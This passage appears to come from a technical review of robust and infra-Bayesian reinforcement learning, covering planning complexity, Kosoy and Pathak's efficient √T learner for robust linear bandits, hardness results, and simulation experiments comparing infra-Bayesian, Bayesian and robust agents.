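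If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, no value can exceed 10, and 88 rounds reduce the error to less than 0.001. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, those rounds take about a billion elementary operations, or a few seconds on a laptop.

Planning can be NP-hard without rectangularity, a result that Ghosh and colleagues credit in their 2026 multi-agent paper to Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013). For example, if 40 yes-or-no factors each affect many states, there are about a trillion combinations, and no known method can always find the worst one without taking exponential time.

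### Learning when the sets are unknown

Appel and Kosoy's √T algorithm for robust MDPs treats a policy for a whole episode as a single action, so in every round it must solve a minimax problem over all policies and all weightings of the hypotheses. With 10 steps, 20 states and 4 actions, there are 4²⁰⁰ (about 10¹²⁰) policies that assign one action to each state and step, which is too many for a computer to list.

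A faster method might exist, since dynamic programming finds the best of 10¹²⁰ policies without listing them. But Kosoy and Pathak note that Appel and Kosoy did not address computational efficiency, and leave efficient learners for that setting as an open problem. Tian and colleagues' algorithm is fast because it runs a separate bandit algorithm in each state, but its regret is of order T^(2/3).

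Kosoy and Pathak call a learner efficient if its running time is polynomial in T and in the size of the problem's description, and its regret is at most a polynomial in that size times T^(1−α), for some fixed α above 0. Regret that grows more slowly than T isn't enough, because a learner that needs 2^d steps of computation could act arbitrarily for the first 2^d rounds and only then start computing. Its running time would be polynomial in T and its regret would eventually grow more slowly than T, but with d = 100 it would learn nothing in any realistic number of rounds.

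### An efficient learner for linear constraints

Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient √T learner for a special case of Kosoy's imprecise bandits, which they call robust bandits. An arm, the bandit term for an action, is a point x in a ball, an outcome is a point y in another ball, and the reward is a linear function of both. Each hypothesis consists of linear constraints on the mean outcome:

$$Cy + Bx + d = 0.$$

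The learner doesn't know C, B or d. In each round nature may choose any distribution whose mean satisfies the true constraints. As in Kosoy's thesis, the solutions must not meet the boundary of the outcome ball at too small an angle.

For example, let an arm be a number x from −1 to 1, let an outcome be a point (y₁, y₂) in a disc of radius 1, and let the reward be y₁ + y₂/2. The true hypothesis requires y₁ to have mean x/2 and does not otherwise constrain y₂. The best arm is x = 1, where the mean of y₁ is 0.5 and nature can make the mean of y₂ as low as −0.87. The guaranteed reward is therefore 0.07.

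**The growing ellipsoid.** The learner combines an arm and its mean outcome into one vector, w = (1, x, y). The true constraints restrict w to a fixed linear subspace, which in the example has three dimensions out of four. Without noise, each observation outside the known part of the subspace would reveal a new dimension, so there could be at most three such observations.

With random outcomes, the learner sees only noisy averages. It therefore keeps an ellipsoid that is long in the directions it has observed and thin in the others:

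$$E_V = \{\,w : w^{\top}V^{-1}w \le 1\,\}.$$

The ellipsoid starts as a ball of radius 1/√n. The learner plays one arm for a block of n rounds and averages the outcomes to get a vector w̄. If w̄ is outside the ellipsoid, the learner adds w̄w̄ᵀ to V, which stretches the ellipsoid to include it. Suppose n is 10,000 and the first block plays arm 1 and averages (0.5, 0). The ellipsoid then extends about 1.5 from its centre in the direction of w̄ but only 0.01 perpendicular to w̄.

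For each arm x, the learner treats a mean y as feasible if (1, x, y) lies in the ellipsoid. If an arm has no feasible mean, the learner plays that arm to learn about it. Otherwise it plays the arm with the best worst case over its feasible means. This choice is optimistic because the worst cases are generally too favourable, since the ellipsoid leaves out means that nature could choose but hasn't chosen yet.

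Suppose nature has so far kept y₂ at 0. The learner then values arm 1 at about 0.5, although the guarantee is only 0.07. If nature continues, the learner earns more than its benchmark. If nature switches to the least favourable y₂, the learner earns 0.07, which still meets the benchmark. The average then lies outside the ellipsoid, so the ellipsoid grows. In other cases optimism can lead the learner to an arm with a poor guarantee, but nature can exploit this only by producing averages that make the learner update.

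**Why blocks give T^(2/3).** Each update at least doubles the determinant of V, which limits the number of updates to order log n. In the example, with blocks of a million rounds, there can be at most 104. A block that ends in an update may lose an amount of order n. In any other block, the loss per round is at most about 1/√n, the size of the noise in the average. Apart from logarithms, the total regret is at most of order

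$$n + \frac{T}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Longer blocks give more accurate averages but make each mistake more expensive. The best compromise is n = T^(2/3), which makes both terms T^(2/3).

**How to reach √T.** A learner with fixed blocks has to finish a block even when its first few outcomes show that the arm is bad. The improved algorithm can stop early. It replaces the ellipsoid's sharp boundary with a penalty p(x, y) = wᵀV⁻¹w, and plays the arm with the highest score

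$$U(x) = \min_{y}\big[\,r(x,y) + \lambda\,p(x,y)\,\big].$$

Kosoy and Pathak prove that, with high probability, the regret after n rounds of a block is at most about λnp + n/λ, where p is the penalty at the average outcome so far. The learner can calculate np after every round, and it ends the block and updates V as soon as np reaches 1. If the penalty is 0.01, the block ends after 100 rounds, but if it is one in a million, the block can last a million rounds.

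There are about log T blocks, and each adds regret of at most about λ, plus 1/λ for each round in the block. Total regret is therefore at most of order λ log T + T/λ, so choosing λ = √T gives regret of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors. For a billion rounds, √T is about 32,000 and T^(2/3) is a million. No learner can do better than order √T in general, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case.

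Finding the best arm in polynomial time takes another step, because the learner must maximise a score that is itself a minimum. The inner minimisation is convex, so duality turns it into a maximisation, and the two maximisations combine into one. The combined problem has a quadratic objective and a small, fixed number of quadratic constraints. It isn't convex, but an algorithm by Daniel Bienstock solves such problems to any required accuracy in polynomial time.

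Kosoy and Pathak proved the T^(2/3) bound mostly themselves and report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved it to √T.

### Small changes that make learning hard

Kosoy and Pathak also show that modest generalisations of this problem are NP-hard. In the table, a simplex is the set of points whose coordinates are non-negative and sum to 1, and a polytope is a bounded region with flat sides.

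| Arms | Outcomes | Constraints | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Ball | Linear | √T regret in polynomial time |
| Simplex | Ball | Linear | √T regret in polynomial time |
| Polytope | Ball | Linear | NP-hard |
| Ball | Simplex | Linear | NP-hard |
| Ball | Ball | Unknown coefficients may multiply arm and outcome together | NP-hard |

A simplex of arms is easy because the learner needs only its corners. Any other arm is no better than choosing a corner at random, so a standard algorithm for a finite number of arms is enough.

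The case with a simplex of outcomes matters for robust MDPs, because a distribution over finitely many next states is a point in a simplex. Kosoy and Pathak's efficient method therefore doesn't carry over directly to them. Their hardness result doesn't rule out an efficient method for robust MDPs, because it concerns a continuous ball of arms, and a robust MDP has a short list of actions in each state.

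In all three NP-hard cases, finding the best arm is hard even for a planner who knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak prove that a fast learner could be used to plan, so learning must be hard too. A robust MDP with separate sets avoids this obstacle because planning is fast. But Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which planning is easy and learning is still hard, so fast planning doesn't guarantee that a fast learner exists.

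### An infra-Bayesian agent in simulation

In a workshop paper, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) implemented an infra-Bayesian agent and compared it with Bayesian ones. Their problems have finitely many outcomes and are stateless, so the agent's actions don't change the situation it faces next. The agent represents its uncertainty as a finite list of a set's extreme points, because the worst case over the set always occurs at one of them, just as a linear function on a polygon has its minimum at a corner.

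When Aryal and colleagues gave the agent a single ordinary prior, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four bandit problems. It also chose correctly in a version of Newcomb's problem whose rules it knew.

In another test, one arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays the second arm, which guarantees an average payoff of at least 0.4 per round. At worst, it averages 0.3 less per round than the better arm would pay, while an agent that always plays the first arm can average 0.5 less. Aryal and colleagues simulated one run per agent and gave the Bayesian agents priors concentrated on single corners of the permitted region. They acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have played the second arm.

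In the most informative test, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also has a trap, a small chance of a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worst case across safe and risky worlds, whereas the Bayesian agents assign a prior probability to being in a risky one. A greedy agent plays the arm that currently looks best, and a Thompson sampling agent draws a world at random from its beliefs and plays the best arm for that world.

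| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Prior probability of a risky world | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | – | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
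| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | – | 0% | 39.6 | 40.0 |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

Regret here is the expected loss compared with the best policy for the true world. The figures fit runs of 100 rounds in which the trap has a 1% chance of going off each time. Pulling the trapped arm then loses 9.6 on average, so the median infra-Bayesian run in the risky setting pulled it once. Aryal and colleagues don't state the number of runs, but the catastrophe rates are all multiples of 0.5%, which is consistent with 200 runs.

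The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than Bayesian agents with a very bad prior, and as well as a greedy Bayesian agent with a good prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about 100 times that of the greedy Bayesian agent because it almost always avoided the better arm. Aryal and colleagues concede that their agent's regret is still linear.

They describe the bad prior as misspecification, but it did not give the truth a probability of zero. Every Bayesian agent gave both kinds of world a positive probability, and the infra-Bayesian agent's set included every world it met. The test therefore compares ways of weighing known possibilities, and does not show what happens when the true environment is missing from the hypothesis class.

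Aryal and colleagues did not include a robust reinforcement learning agent. Including one would have made no difference in the test with intervals, because a robust planner with the same intervals also plays the second arm every time. The two agents could behave differently in the trap test. A robust planner that never revised its set would have to allow for a trap on either arm in every round, so its best policy would be to toss a coin. In a risky world, this policy would lose an average of 480 over 100 rounds. A fairer comparison would use a robust planner that rebuilds its uncertainty set as data arrive, as Schnitzer and colleagues' method does.

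### Robust policies in a changed environment

He et al. trained their robust algorithm, ORBIT, in one environment and tested it in others. They trained for 1,000 episodes, averaged 500 runs in each test environment, and repeated the whole experiment 20 times. They compared ORBIT with a non-robust version of the same algorithm.

Their first test problem has three steps and five actions, numbered 0 to 4. At the start, action 0 has a 50% chance of leading to a state that pays 1 per step. Action 4 has only a 10% chance of this, but pays 0.2 at once and usually leads to a state where the agent can collect more small rewards. In the test environments, a fraction q of the transitions to the good state lead instead to a state that pays nothing.

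The problem is small enough to solve exactly. The best policy for the training environment starts with action 0 and is worth 1.112 − q in the test environments. For all the uncertainty sets He and colleagues used, the robust policy takes action 4 throughout and is worth 0.624 − 0.2q. The robust policy earns 0.49 less if nothing changes (q = 0), but it is better once q exceeds 0.61. This agrees with the experiment, in which every robust policy beat the non-robust one when q was above 0.6.

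The total variation set, with a radius of 0.5, is just large enough to contain the test kernels for all values of q, and it gives a floor of 0.28. At q = 1 the robust policy still earns 0.42, while the non-robust one earns 0.11. The χ² and KL divergence sets do not contain the test probabilities for action 0 once q exceeds about 0.58 and 0.70, respectively. But the robust policy never takes action 0, and the probabilities for action 4 remain inside both sets, so the policy's floor still holds.

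He and colleagues also used Frozen Lake, a standard test in which an agent must cross slippery ice without falling into holes. During testing, the agent moved in the opposite direction from the one it chose with a probability of up to 0.3. On open ice, a probability of 0.15 changes the next-state distribution by 0.135 in total variation, which is within their radius of 0.15. At 0.2 the change is 0.18, so the test kernel is outside the set and the floor no longer applies. Across the whole range, the robust policies did better than the non-robust ones in most cases.

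A robust policy helps only if its set includes environments that call for different behaviour. *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested this with a gambler who bets on coin flips. When the sets were centred on coins that strongly favoured the gambler, the robust policies were the same as the ordinary one. With better-placed sets, a larger radius gave a higher winning rate on test coins that were fair or unfavourable.

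Another experiment by He and colleagues confirms that rarely visited states limit learning. The agent has ten actions to choose from in the decisive state. It reaches that state with probability β in training but β + 1/3 in the worst case. The learned policies got worse as β got smaller. With β = 0.01, an agent visits the state about ten times in 1,000 episodes, enough to try each action about once.

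Ghosh and colleagues also report low regret for their algorithm, RVI, on the gambler's problem and Frozen Lake, averaged over 10 runs. But they measure each policy by its worst case inside the uncertainty set, so they assume that the true environment is in the set instead of testing it. He and colleagues' tests are more demanding because the test environments can be outside the set. We could check which ones were inside only because He and colleagues wrote the environments themselves. Their results don't show whether a real lake or machine is within 0.15 of its simulator.
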